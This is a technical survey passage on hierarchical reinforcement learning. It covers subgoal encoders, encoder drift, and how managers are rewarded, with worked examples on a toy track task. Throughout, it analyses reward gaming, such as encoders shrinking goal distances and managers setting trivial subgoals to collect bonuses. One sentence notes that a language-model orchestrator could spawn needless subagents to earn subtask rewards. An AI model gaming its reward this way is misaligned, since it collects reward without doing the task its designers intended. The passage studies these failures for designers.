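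Standard reinforcement learning algorithms treat the reward as a plain number, so its gradient reaches the encoder only if the designer builds the agent as one differentiable system and leaves that path open. End-to-end training, in which the agent's reinforcement learning objective also shapes the goal space, has produced poor results. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that FeUdal Networks still had a success rate of zero after 70 million training steps in a simulated maze. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) also reports poor results from an encoder trained through the manager's objective.

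Both papers attribute these failures to how little the objective constrains the goal space, and neither reports an encoder that shortened its distances to gain reward. The gradient argument shows that an encoder has an incentive to do so, which a designer should remove, but the failures of end-to-end training are not evidence that any encoder has done so.

### How much task return a lossy encoder can cost

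An encoder that compresses the state has to lose something, and the designer needs to know how much task return the loss can cost. Nachum and colleagues proved an upper limit. In the simplest version, the manager sets a goal at every step, and the worker responds with the action that maximises its internal reward exactly. The encoder shapes that reward, so it determines which actions the manager can bring about. The proof has three steps:

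1. For each state s and action a, find the goal h(s, a) that makes the worker's action most similar to a in its effect. Let ε be the largest difference that remains, over all states and actions, between the two distributions of the next state. The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.
2. Take the best possible policy and replace each of its actions with the goal that imitates it. Each replacement shifts the distribution of the next state by at most ε. Over the whole discounted future, the shares of time that the two agents spend in each state then differ by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total.
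3. The return is the average reward under these shares, divided by 1 − γ. If no reward is larger than R in size, the imitating agent loses at most

   2γRε / (1 − γ)².

The best manager does at least as well as this imitation, so the same limit applies to it. If the manager sets a goal only every k steps, ε has to cover every possible behaviour over k steps, with most weight on the final state. The factor multiplying ε becomes 2γR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ)), which is about 52R for γ = 0.9 and k = 4. With rewards between 0 and R, no return can exceed 10R, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.19.

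On the track, an encoder that keeps only the hand's position fails this test. From (4, 4), the hand can move right with the block, to (5, 5), or without it, to (5, 4). Both states have the code 5, so the worker gets the same reward for both under every goal. It always breaks the tie the same way, so no goal can make it choose the other move. The two outcomes don't overlap, so ε is 1 and the theorem doesn't rule out any loss, however large.

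With φ = (hand, 0.1 × block), the goals (5, 0.5) and (5, 0.4) separate the two moves, so ε is 0 and the theorem guarantees that the best manager loses nothing. But with this encoder, a worker that learns from noisy estimates can easily settle on moving the hand alone. The theorem rules out this failure by assuming that the worker maximises its reward exactly.

To turn the result into a training objective, Nachum and colleagues treat the encoder as a model of what happens next:

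K(s′ | s, a) ∝ ρ(s′) exp(−D(φ(s′), h(s, a))).

Here ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in stored experience, and h is a second network that trains with the encoder. The model K gives high probability to states whose codes lie near h(s, a). Suppose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly K predicts the true next state, is at most ε²/8 everywhere. By Pinsker's inequality, the outcome of a then lies within ε/2 of K in total variation. The outcome of the worker's action is at least as close to K as the outcome of a, so it also lies within ε/2, and the two outcomes differ by at most ε. The claim about the worker's action requires two extra terms in the worker's reward, log ρ(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a), where P is the true probability of the next state, so it doesn't apply to a worker rewarded only by the plain distance.

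The objective also penalises collapse, in which all states share one code. K then reduces to ρ, which predicts the next state badly because it ignores the current state and the action.

The guarantee concerns the worst case over all states and behaviours, but training minimises an average over the replay buffer, with recorded action sequences in place of policies. If the block moves in only one record out of a thousand, an encoder that ignores it can have a low average error and still have an ε of 1. The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder. After the halving on the track, ε is still 0, although half the replay buffer may contradict the other half. The theorem compares the best possible managers and does not cover how long a manager needs to find good goals.

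The experiments trained the encoder together with both policies for 10 million steps on simulated robots, mostly a four-legged one called the ant. Except on the simple point-mass tasks, only the new objective performed nearly as well as using the robot's true x and y coordinates as the goal space. A variational autoencoder did badly, probably because it has to reconstruct everything in the observation, including fast-changing joint velocities that hardly matter.

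In one test that closely resembles the track, the ant had to push a small block through a corridor. Nachum and colleagues altered either the ant's or the block's coordinates in the observations of a successful run. Altering the block's coordinates changed the codes much more, except near the beginning of the run, where both mattered. So the objective can give a relevant object enough weight, at least in experience where the object moves.

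### Slowly changing features

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, chose a simpler objective for their method, LESSON. A manager that decides only every k steps has little use for features that change at every step, such as sensor noise. The encoder should therefore give neighbouring states similar codes. On its own, this objective has a useless best solution, φ(s) = 0 for every state, which is total collapse. LESSON prevents it by pushing states k steps apart away from each other until they are at least a margin m apart. In the form that later work adopted, the loss is

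‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖ + max(0, m − ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊ₖ)‖).

Suppose the hand moves one unit right at every step, k is 4, m is 1, and the code is a single number, a × hand. The loss is then a + max(0, 1 − 4a). A collapsed encoder, with a = 0, has a loss of 1. The minimum loss is 0.25, at a = 0.25, and halving a from there raises the loss to 0.625. The margin sets a unit of distance, which discourages both collapse and the shrinking in the earlier example.

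The loss doesn't determine direction, though. An encoder with a = −0.25 gets the same loss on the same path, and in two dimensions, so does any rotation of the goal space. The loss also doesn't require the encoder to represent the block. If the block never moves in the recorded experience, its weight in the code affects neither term.

Li and colleagues support the objective with a theorem about exploration. If an agent can set goals for only a limited number of features, and the manager picks nearby goals at random, choosing the slowest features brings the agent closest to a broad target distribution of states. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, an optimal worker and independent features. The hand and the block violate the independence assumption because they move together whenever the hand carries the block. The theorem also does not show whether the task depends on the slow features.

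LESSON updates the encoder and the worker at every step, so the worker's reward changes at the same pace as its policy. In Ant Maze, a U-shaped corridor, its success rate averaged over ten runs reached 100 percent after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the method of Nachum and colleagues. The task reward was dense, meaning the agent received feedback on its distance from the target at every step. When Li and colleagues began training on a new task with an encoder and worker from another task, the agent learned faster and reached a better final result. This suggests the goal space had captured something general about moving the robot.

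### Anchoring the codes

HESS, the method from *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, keeps LESSON's loss and adds a penalty for moving codes that already fit:

λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖,

where φ_old is the encoder before the current update. The weight λ is 0.1 for the 30 percent of stored samples with the lowest loss and 0 for the others. Codes in familiar regions therefore tend to stay in place while those in new regions remain free to move. If (8, 8) belongs to the anchored group on the track, the halving moves its code by 4.02 and costs 0.40. Because φ_old advances with every update, many small changes can still add up.

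HESS also gives the worker both the state and its current code. Before the halving, a worker at (8, 8) with the stored goal (8, 0.8) receives the code (8, 0.8) and a reward of 0. After the halving, the same state and goal come with the code (4, 0.4) and a reward of −4.02. The worker's input now includes everything needed to compute the reward, so its value network no longer has to fit two rewards to one input. The worker still has to learn how its actions change the new code, and the added input doesn't help the manager, which receives only the state.

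Li and colleagues plotted the codes of five paths through an image-based version of Ant Maze at several stages of training. With the penalty, the codes near the start hardly changed after 250,000 steps. Without it, all the codes kept moving, so the manager needed a goal above the start at 250,000 steps and one to the right of it at 650,000. LESSON's loss does not penalize this kind of rotation.

In their tasks, the robot received a single reward for reaching a distant target. HESS clearly outperformed LESSON, which could hardly solve them. But HESS also has a strategy for choosing unexplored goals, and success fell sharply when the researchers removed one part of it. The benefit of stable codes is therefore better measured by comparing HESS with and without the penalty. That benefit was larger in tasks with images than in tasks with coordinates, where the encoder generalised well anyway.

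Drift also distorted the exploration strategy. HESS counts visits to small cells of the goal space, and each time the encoder changes, the counts mix old and new positions. At the edge of the explored area, the counts did not rise even when the robot went there often, so familiar places kept looking new. HESS therefore also had to measure how close the worker gets to such goals.

### Codes from a Gaussian process

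Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, treat the encoder's output as uncertain. In their method, HLPS, a neural network first gives each state a provisional code f. HLPS regards f as a noisy reading of the true code z. It also assumes that similar states have similar true codes, with a correlation that fades with distance. This assumption is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. The final code is the average that the distribution predicts once it has taken the provisional codes into account,

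Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F,

where F contains the provisional codes, C the assumed covariances between states, σ² the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Each state's final code depends on the network's outputs for similar states as well as its own. For two nearly identical states, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives both the code (f₁ + f₂)/3. If f₁ jumps by 0.3, both codes move by only 0.1, so a sudden change in the network's output for one state has a limited effect. But the formula is linear in F. If the network halves all its outputs while C and σ² stay the same, all final codes halve too, so smoothing does not prevent a change of scale shared by all states.

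During a run, HLPS computes the code for the current state from both that state and earlier ones. The code can therefore depend on the path the agent took, which complicates any check that compares the codes of fixed states over time.

Wang and colleagues compared HLPS with HESS and LESSON on harder versions of the ant tasks, with random starting and target positions and, in most tests, noise in the robot's position. In Ant Push, the robot must push a block aside, and in Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across the block. The table gives final success rates averaged over ten runs.

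| Task | LESSON | HESS | HLPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, noise, sparse reward | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Ant Push, noise, sparse reward | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Ant Fall, noise, sparse reward | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Four rooms, noise, sparse reward, images | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Ant Fall, no noise, dense reward | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

HLPS also performed best without noise, so robustness to noise can't fully explain its advantage. In an ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the Gaussian process but replaced their loss with one like LESSON's. This version performed only slightly worse than the full method and much better than a version with neither the Gaussian process nor their loss, which suggests that the Gaussian process accounts for most of the gain.

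The result for HESS in Ant Fall is surprising, since HESS has a penalty against drift and LESSON doesn't. Wang and colleagues report that the codes of both methods kept shifting there, while those of HLPS barely changed after 5 million steps. They attribute HESS's result to its visit counts, which directed the robot towards unreachable goals. If so, partly stabilising the encoder can be worse than not stabilising it when the manager's exploration relies on stable codes.

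Most of this evidence about drift is pictures of the goal space shown beside curves of task success. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) likewise plots its learned space after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 episodes and finds that connections between subgoal codes match those in the state space. This match is useful for planning but doesn't rule out drift, because rotating the whole goal space would preserve every connection while changing what each stored vector means.

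### Freezing, slow updates and blocked gradients

Freezing the encoder ends drift. Nachum and colleagues trained an encoder in Ant Maze, froze it, and used it to train new policies in a reflected maze and in Ant Push. The policies performed well in both, so a frozen encoder can be good enough for one robot in similar surroundings. But freezing also makes any existing aliasing permanent. On the track, an encoder frozen before the block had ever moved might never represent the block.

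Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and joint training in a different type of system in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They first trained a base model to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order, in a grid world or with the simulated ant. They then added a second network, the metacontroller, which steers the base model by altering its internal activations. The metacontroller picks a code, keeps it for a variable number of steps and then switches to another. It acts roughly as the manager and the base model as the worker, although there is no internal reward for reaching goals. The training loss combines the error in predicting actions with a penalty on the information in the codes.

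With a frozen base model, the metacontroller's switches coincided almost perfectly with the recorded agents' changes of subgoal, although the data did not mark these changes. When the researchers trained both networks together, training still minimised the loss, but for most strengths of the penalty the metacontroller switched once at the beginning and never again. In those cases, the networks achieved a low loss without producing the division into subgoals that the researchers wanted.

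Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on longer tasks, with one reward for completing a whole sequence of subgoals in a new order. The agent with the frozen model reached a high success rate, while the jointly trained agent stayed near zero. But the jointly trained agent had also skipped pretraining, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The base model had already seen the individual subgoals before they froze it, so freezing does less harm here than it would to an agent that still has to discover them. They also advise caution because their tasks were small and controlled.

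The interval between encoder updates is a compromise between keeping goals stable and keeping the encoder up to date. HESS updates its encoder every 100 episodes, or every 50,000 steps in Ant Maze, so that the goals keep their meaning between updates. An interval of 50 episodes made results slightly worse, which fits the idea that more frequent changes disturb the policies. With an interval of 500 episodes, the agent hardly ever learned to solve the image-based maze, because the encoder fell too far behind the worker's experience. The useful range probably depends on how fast the agent reaches new states, which a designer can't know beforehand.

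Blocking gradients removes the incentive to earn reward by changing the encoder, but the codes still change whenever the encoder's own objective or data do. Director also keeps its goal autoencoder out of the worker's reward, but the encoder then no longer learns from the worker which distinctions matter for control.

Some gradients from the worker are harmless, however. HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, trains its encoder on value estimates and then freezes it. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* trains the encoder on the worker's loss instead. This loss is low when the worker assigns high probability to the recorded actions that led to progress. Shrinking all distances doesn't make those actions easier to predict, so the encoder has to keep the information that tells them apart, such as the direction on the number line. In a test that supplied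 correct subgoals from an optimal path, the worker succeeded more often with this encoder than with HIQL's, so better subgoals can't explain the difference.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes gradients from both the worker's and the manager's loss into the encoder for its maze tasks, and reports slightly better performance. The manager's loss is riskier because it is low when the manager correctly predicts the code of the state k steps ahead, which is easiest if all states have the same code. A designer who lets both losses train the encoder therefore relies on the worker's loss to prevent this collapse, since a collapsed code would give the worker no information about which action to take.

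## Training the manager to set useful goals

Even with a stable encoder that represents the block, the manager can set subgoals that don't help the agent finish the task. Whether it gains anything by doing so depends on its reward.

### Task reward alone and task reward with a bonus

In the basic scheme, the manager receives only the task reward. Suppose it decides every four steps on the track and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per decision. If it sets (4, 4) and then (8, 8), it receives 1 on the second decision, which is worth 0.9 at the start. If it sets the trivial goal (0, 2) first, the reward comes one decision later and is worth 0.81. A trivial goal therefore reduces the manager's discounted reward, but only after the first success, when the manager begins to learn what each goal leads to.

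The usual faults of such a manager are goals that the worker can't reach and goals that carry no information. A manager that always sets (8, 8) earns as much as one that sets (4, 4) first, provided the worker can make the whole trip. Even (10, 10) works, because the block reaches (8, 8) on the way. In the mazes of Luo and colleagues, the manager of HIRO, an influential two-level agent, had to set distant subgoals to guide the worker. The task can still get done with such goals, but they give little help to a worker that can't yet make the trip.

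A bonus for each subgoal the worker reaches can encourage the manager to set trivial subgoals. Suppose an episode has ten subgoals, and the manager receives a reward of 0.1 for each one the worker reaches and 1 for finishing the task. Ten trivial subgoals yield a total reward of 1.0. If the worker reaches useful subgoals 80 percent of the time, they yield an expected reward of 0.8 plus the probability of finishing the task, so trivial subgoals yield more when that probability is below 20 percent.

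More generally, with N subgoals, a bonus b, a success rate q on useful goals, a task reward R and a chance p of finishing, useful goals pay more only if

pR > Nb(1 − q).

Cutting the bonus to 0.01 lowers the required chance from 20 percent to 2 percent. But early in training the worker may reach only a tenth of the useful goals, which raises the required chance to 90 percent with the larger bonus and 9 percent with the smaller one. The actual chance at that stage is close to zero, so a bonus of any size favours trivial goals.

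The incentive to set trivial goals remains once the agent can do the task. If three useful goals are enough and the episode has room for ten, the manager can fill the other seven places with trivial goals and collect 0.7. Similarly, a language-model orchestrator rewarded for completed subtasks could gain by spawning needless subagents. A novelty bonus like Director's pushes the manager away from trivial goals, since the present state offers little novelty.

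Recent agents differ in whether they reward the manager for choosing nearby subgoals. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* uses such a bonus and measures closeness in the learned goal space, which can account for a wall between two places that look close. But the manager's reward then depends on the encoder, and if the encoder collapsed, every subgoal would earn nearly the full bonus. The agent in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* has no such bonus and relies on entropy regularisation, a reward for varied choices, to keep exploring.

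### Correcting records of an earlier worker

A manager rewarded only for the task can still misjudge a goal because of old experience. Suppose that early in training it set the goal (4, 4) at the start of an episode, and the worker moved the hand to 4 without the block. The replay buffer then records that the goal (4, 4) led to the state (4, 2). Even after the worker learns to carry the block, this record still lowers the manager's estimate of the goal's value.

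Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with HIRO. Before the manager trains on an old record, HIRO replaces the goal with one for which the present worker would have acted as the old worker did. It works in three steps:

1. Collect ten candidate goals, written as displacements from the starting state. One is the original goal, one is the displacement the agent actually achieved, and the other eight are random draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on the achieved displacement.
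2. Give each candidate the score −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖², where aᵢ is the recorded action, μ is the action the present worker would take, and gᵢ is the candidate goal adjusted for the distance already covered.
3. Put the candidate with the highest score into the record.

An action on the track can be written as a pair: the hand's movement, then 1 for carrying the block or 0 for leaving it. The old worker chose (1, 0) four times. For the goal (4, 4), the present worker would choose (1, 0) twice and (1, 1) twice, so the score is −1. For the goal (4, 2), it would repeat the old worker's actions, so the score is 0. HIRO therefore changes the goal in the record to (4, 2), and the failure is no longer recorded under (4, 4).

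Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks with the simulated ant. Over ten runs, the best policy from 10 million training steps had an average success rate of 0.99 in Ant Maze, 0.92 in Ant Push and 0.66 in Ant Fall. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Without the relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse in Ant Push and Ant Fall.

They also trained the worker for 2 million steps on random goals and then froze it, so that old records would stay correct. This beat HIRO in Ant Gather, where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, which suggests that relabelling removes only part of the problem. It did worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs different skills at different stages and can learn them only once the agent reaches those stages.

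Relabelling corrects the manager's estimates of what its goals lead to, but it has no direct effect on whether the goals are useful or reachable. In Ant Push, a robot that heads straight for the target pushes a block into its own path, so a subgoal on the straight line is easy to reach but makes the task harder. HIRO's manager can learn this only from the task reward. Relabelling also adapts the manager to the current worker, which risks the stalled exploration that Luo and colleagues described.

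### Hindsight and subgoal tests

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) takes the opposite approach and trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) does this by replacing a missed subgoal in the record with the state the worker reached. If the manager sets (8, 8) and the worker is at (4, 4) when its time runs out, HAC records that the manager set (4, 4) and the worker reached it. The manager can learn from this record even while the worker is still unreliable.

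The manager receives a reward of −1 for each decision that does not reach the task's goal and 0 for one that does. This discourages trivial goals, because each one uses up a decision. To avoid a long run of only −1 rewards, HAC also applies hindsight experience replay to the task's goal, which guarantees at least one record of a success.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) gives a small example in which an agent has to walk from square 1 to square 5. The worker gets two steps for each goal the manager sets. Suppose the worker always steps right and the manager keeps setting square 5 until it finds something better. After the first episode, the manager has a record of setting square 5 from square 3 and getting there. Two steps into the second episode, it gains a record that treats square 3 as the goal it set from square 1, although it has never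 set square 3. Together, the two records form a complete plan. An agent without a hierarchy needs at least four episodes.

After this replacement, the manager's records contain only subgoals that the worker reached within H steps, where H is the number of steps it has per subgoal. The neural network that estimates the value of subgoals still outputs values for more distant ones, but no data constrain those values. If they happen to be high, the manager sets subgoals that the worker can't reach.

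HAC also tests some subgoals, with a probability of 0.3 in the experiments. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without the random variation it uses for exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the manager gets an extra record with a reward of −H and no later reward. The network's outputs are limited to the range from −H to 0, so −H is the worst possible value.

Every record carries this penalty when the goal is too far away. If only a better worker could reach the goal reliably, the estimate averages records with and without the penalty. Suppose H is 10 and the buffer has nine records that value the goal at −3 and one failed test at −10. The average is −3.7, which makes the goal less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

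Levy and colleagues compared the full method with two variants, using agents with three levels. Without subgoal testing, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and the value estimates for these subgoals were high. In the other variant, the upper level received the penalty for every miss, including misses caused by the worker's exploration. This variant also performed significantly worse than the full method, which Levy and colleagues think was probably because it led to overly cautious subgoals.

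With their exploration settings, the pressure towards nearby goals could be strong. Outside the tests, each level chooses 20 percent of its actions completely at random. A sequence of two actions has a 64 percent chance of containing no random action, while a sequence of ten has an 11 percent chance. Not every random action causes a miss, but a distant goal is much more likely to bring a penalty unrelated to its quality.

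The comparisons between HAC and HIRO conflict. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, two-level HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on an inverted pendulum, a robot arm and a simulated ant. They attribute this partly to HIRO's lack of hindsight, which matters when rewards are rare. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's relabelling worked better than HAC's in a U-shaped ant maze, averaged over five runs, and that both beat an agent without relabelling. In *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020), another group reused hindsight for goals, hindsight for subgoals and subgoal testing, and found all three effective.

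The choice between them therefore depends on the task, and neither guarantees a useful goal. Dwiel and colleagues found that HAC's remedies could not compensate for even one unnecessary coordinate in the goal space.

### Keeping subgoals within reach

The manager learns from a failed test that a goal was bad, but not which nearby goal would have been better. Zhang and colleagues' method, HRAC, provides this information by estimating how many steps a goal would take. The shortest transition distance from one state to another is the expected number of steps under the policy that gets there fastest. A subgoal is adjacent if this distance is at most k, the number of steps the worker has to reach it.

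Restricting the manager to adjacent subgoals does not reduce performance if the environment has no randomness, every state is reachable from every other, and the worker is optimal. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues take the shortest path to a distant goal and replace the goal with the state k steps along that path. The first k steps are also a shortest path to this closer goal, so the worker takes the same actions. On the track, (8, 8) is eight steps from the start, and with k = 4 the manager can set (4, 4) instead.

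The proof does not cover environments with randomness. Suppose the worker reaches a subgoal in 2 steps with probability 0.9 and in 30 steps with probability 0.1. The average is 4.8 steps, so a limit of 4 would exclude a subgoal that the worker usually reaches in time.

In training, HRAC replaces the strict limit with a penalty on the manager,

η max(d/k − 1, 0),

where d is the distance in steps and η is a weight. For k = 4, a goal eight steps away costs η and a goal four steps away costs nothing. Unlike a bonus for closeness, this penalty gives no further advantage to a goal that is one step away or to the present state.

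The agent has to learn d from experience. It divides the goal space into cells and records every pair of cells it has moved between in at most k steps at any point in training. A neural network then learns to place the cells in each recorded pair close together and other cells far apart. The penalty is a smooth function of the network's output, so its gradient gives the direction in which the manager should move a goal that is too far away.

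Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO and other agents on two grid-world tasks and three tasks with the simulated ant, with five runs each. HRAC matched HIRO in a maze with frequent rewards and did better on the other tasks. It performed about as well as a version with a perfect table of adjacent cells, so the learned distances were accurate enough. It outperformed a version that subtracted a fixed penalty for non-adjacent goals, as HAC does. HRAC reached similar final results in Ant Gather and Ant Maze when the ant's position was noisy.

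The goal space in all these tasks was the agent's position in two dimensions. One task required the agent to fetch a key before opening a chest. Subgoals could lead the agent to the key but couldn't specify that it should have the key afterwards. The table grows quickly with more dimensions, and on the track it would contain no adjacent pairs with the block in a new place until the worker had moved the block.

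### Subgoals that suit the present worker

The adjacency limit depends on what a perfect worker could do. Luo and colleagues instead measure how well the present worker does, with a ratio they call subgoal reachability:

ρ = (distance to the subgoal at the end) / (distance to the subgoal at the beginning).

A lower ratio of final to initial distance from the goal is better. A worker that goes from a distance of 10 to 3 has a ratio of 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 of a worker that goes from 5 to 2, even though the first worker ends further from its goal. Dividing by the initial distance is meant to stop the manager from improving the ratio just by setting nearby goals. But a trivial goal has an initial distance of 0, and the ratio is then defined as 0, the best possible value.

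BrHPO uses the ratio ρ at both levels. The worker's reward falls by λ₂ρ. The manager's value estimates include only the task reward, and the penalty λ₁ρ is applied when the manager updates its policy. The update also favours varied choices. If every subgoal has the same estimated value and a fixed ratio, the best policy chooses subgoals with probabilities proportional to exp(−λ₁ρ). With λ₁ = 1, a trivial goal is then about 2.7 times as likely as one that the worker makes no progress towards. Before the first success, the manager therefore chooses trivial goals more often but keeps trying others.

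In simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, BrHPO learned faster and reached higher success rates than HIRO and several other agents. Removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's. When λ₁ was too large, the manager overweighted reachability and explored less, as expected from the bonus arithmetic. When it was too small, the manager did not account for what the worker could do. In Ant Maze, success stayed around 0.9 whether subgoals lasted 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps.

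Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent's return can fall below the best possible return, and a smaller ratio tightens this limit. But for γ = 0.9 and k = 4, one term in the limit is about 525 times the largest reward even if the ratio is always 0. If no reward is negative, returns lie between 0 and 10 times the largest reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, and the evidence for BrHPO comes from its experiments.

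The next table shows three of these measures for a worker that can move the hand on the track but can't yet carry the block. The manager sets a subgoal at (0, 2), and the worker has four steps.

| Subgoal | HAC's subgoal test | HRAC's penalty, for η = 1 | BrHPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the present state | passed | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 2), hand alone | passed | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4), hand and block | missed, −4 | 0 | 0.33 |
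| (8, 8), block delivered | missed, −4 | 1 | 0.71 |

HAC's test and BrHPO's ratio both favour goals that move the hand alone over goals that also bring the block. Moving only the hand may suit the worker for now, but if the manager stops setting (4, 4), the worker gets less practice at carrying the block. HRAC doesn't penalise (4, 4), since a perfect worker could reach it, but gives it no advantage over the present state. Only the task reward can show that (4, 4) is useful, and the agent gets no task reward until the block reaches 8.

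### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the manager a direct share in the worker's success. Their method, CHER, maximises

J = J_task + λ J_worker,

where J_task is the manager's expected task return, J_worker is the worker's expected return from its internal reward, and λ is a weight. The purpose is to help the manager distinguish a goal that is useless from one that the worker simply can't reach yet.

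CHER feeds the manager's output directly into the worker's networks during training, so the gradient of the worker's expected return passes back through the goal to the manager. This gradient measures how a small change in the goal would affect that return. With a distance-based reward, part of the gradient moves the goal towards the worker's current state, which makes the goal trivial. The task return can move the goal away again, but before the first success the estimated task return may be almost the same for all goals, in which case it does little to prevent trivial goals.

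On the track, the worker's rewards total −11 on the way to (4, 4) and −12 from there to (8, 8). A manager that sets these two goals and gets the block delivered has an undiscounted objective of 1 − 23λ, while a manager that sets (0, 2) throughout has an objective of 0. With λ = 0.01, setting the two useful goals is better if the chance of success is above 23 percent, assuming the worker follows the same path whether or not the task reward arrives. With λ above about 0.043, setting (0, 2) throughout is better even if success is certain.

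Kreidieh and colleagues used weights between 0.005 and 0.02, though these can't be compared directly with the track because the rewards have different scales. In Ant Gather, CHER reached a maximum return of 4.10, against 3.04 for the same agent with λ = 0. In a simulated highway where automated vehicles have to reduce congestion, CHER reached 4,546 against 3,852. These returns are averages over ten runs. In both tasks, CHER learned more slowly at first. In an ant maze, CHER made no difference for a target straight ahead, but the agent learned to reach harder targets several hundred thousand steps earlier.

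They then varied the weight λ in Ant Gather. Small weights improved the worker's internal return without noticeably affecting task performance. Moderate weights slowed early learning but improved final results, and large weights slowed training further or stopped it.

Large weights may have failed because the pull on the manager was too strong for stable learning. The failure looks like the result of a manager choosing trivial goals, but such goals should have raised the worker's return, and it was not much higher than with the best weight. CHER also did less well when Luo and colleagues tested it in larger and partially observed ant mazes, where its results fluctuated and its success rates were low.

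The evidence that success bonuses cause trivial goals is therefore indirect. In the tests of HAC, BrHPO and CHER, too much weight on the worker's success made the agent perform worse, but none of these tests measured how many subgoals the worker had already met when it received them.

### Goals from an opponent

Asymmetric self-play rewards the goal-setter for goals that its partner finds difficult. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. A setter acts in the environment for a while and stops. A solver then has to reach the same final state from the same starting point, or, in another version, undo what the setter did. The solver's reward is higher the faster it finishes. The setter's reward is proportional to

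max(0, t_solver − t_setter),

where the two times are the numbers of steps each of them takes. If the solver fails, its time counts as all the steps left in the episode.

The setter gets no reward for a trivial goal, because the solver finishes at least as quickly. In the repeating version, the setter can't set an impossible goal if the environment has no randomness, because it has just reached the state itself. The setter also has a reason to choose the easiest goal that the solver can't yet manage. Suppose an episode on the track has 20 steps and the solver can't carry the block. If the setter carries the block to 4, it uses 4 steps and the solver spends the remaining 16 without reaching the goal, so the difference is 12. If the setter carries the block to 8, it uses 8 steps and the solver spends 12, so the difference is only 4. Once the solver can bring the block to 4 in four steps, the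 setter gets no reward for that goal and has to look for a harder one.

Whether these safeguards work depends on the environment. In the version where the solver has to undo the setter's actions, the setter could push a block into a chasm where the solver can't retrieve it, which would earn the setter a high reward for an impossible goal.

The setter's reward also doesn't depend on the task. Carrying the block left to 0 can earn the setter as much as carrying it the same distance towards 8. Asymmetric self-play can therefore give a worker varied practice, but a manager with a particular task to complete still needs the task reward to choose among the skills the worker has learned.

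### Managers that exploit their own model

Even without a success bonus, if a learned model predicts the manager's task reward, the manager has an incentive to choose goals for which the prediction is too high.

*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) found this to be a central problem in a system with a stack of world models. The lowest model predicts individual steps of the environment, and each model above it predicts longer stretches at a time. The upper agent chooses a compact abstract action, its model predicts the resulting state and the reward, and a decoder turns that state into a goal for the agent below. All the agents train on sequences that the models predict.

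The agent made decisions at two levels of abstraction, but its final returns were no better than with conventional methods. Schiewer and colleagues identified exploitation of the upper model as a central obstacle to better performance.

Choosing the best of many predictions is enough to cause this. Suppose all 121 subgoals on the track are worth 0, and the model's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.26 on average, but a manager that chooses that subgoal will receive 0. Trying the subgoal can correct its prediction, but the manager then chooses another subgoal whose prediction is too high.

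Prediction errors also accumulate. According to Schiewer and colleagues, a model of this type is usually reliable for at most 15 to 20 predicted steps. An upper model covers more time with the same number of predictions. But it learns from recorded trajectories, so it may predict a state that the current worker can't reach.

Without subgoal testing, the manager in HAC failed for a similar reason. It overestimated the reward for distant goals and so chose them. In both cases the reward from the environment was correct, and the manager scored well only by its own estimate of that reward. The worker does not cause this failure and may even reach every subgoal.

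### When the division itself disappears

In some hierarchical agents, the manager chooses among options instead of setting subgoals. An option is a sub-policy with its own rule for when to stop. In option collapse, either every option stops after a single step or one option runs for the whole episode. Nachum and colleagues and Schiewer and colleagues both describe this as common when the agent learns the stopping rules without extra constraints. The task reward doesn't prevent it, because a single policy that acts at every step can earn as much as a set of options. The jointly trained metacontroller of Kobayashi and colleagues failed in a similar way, switching only once.

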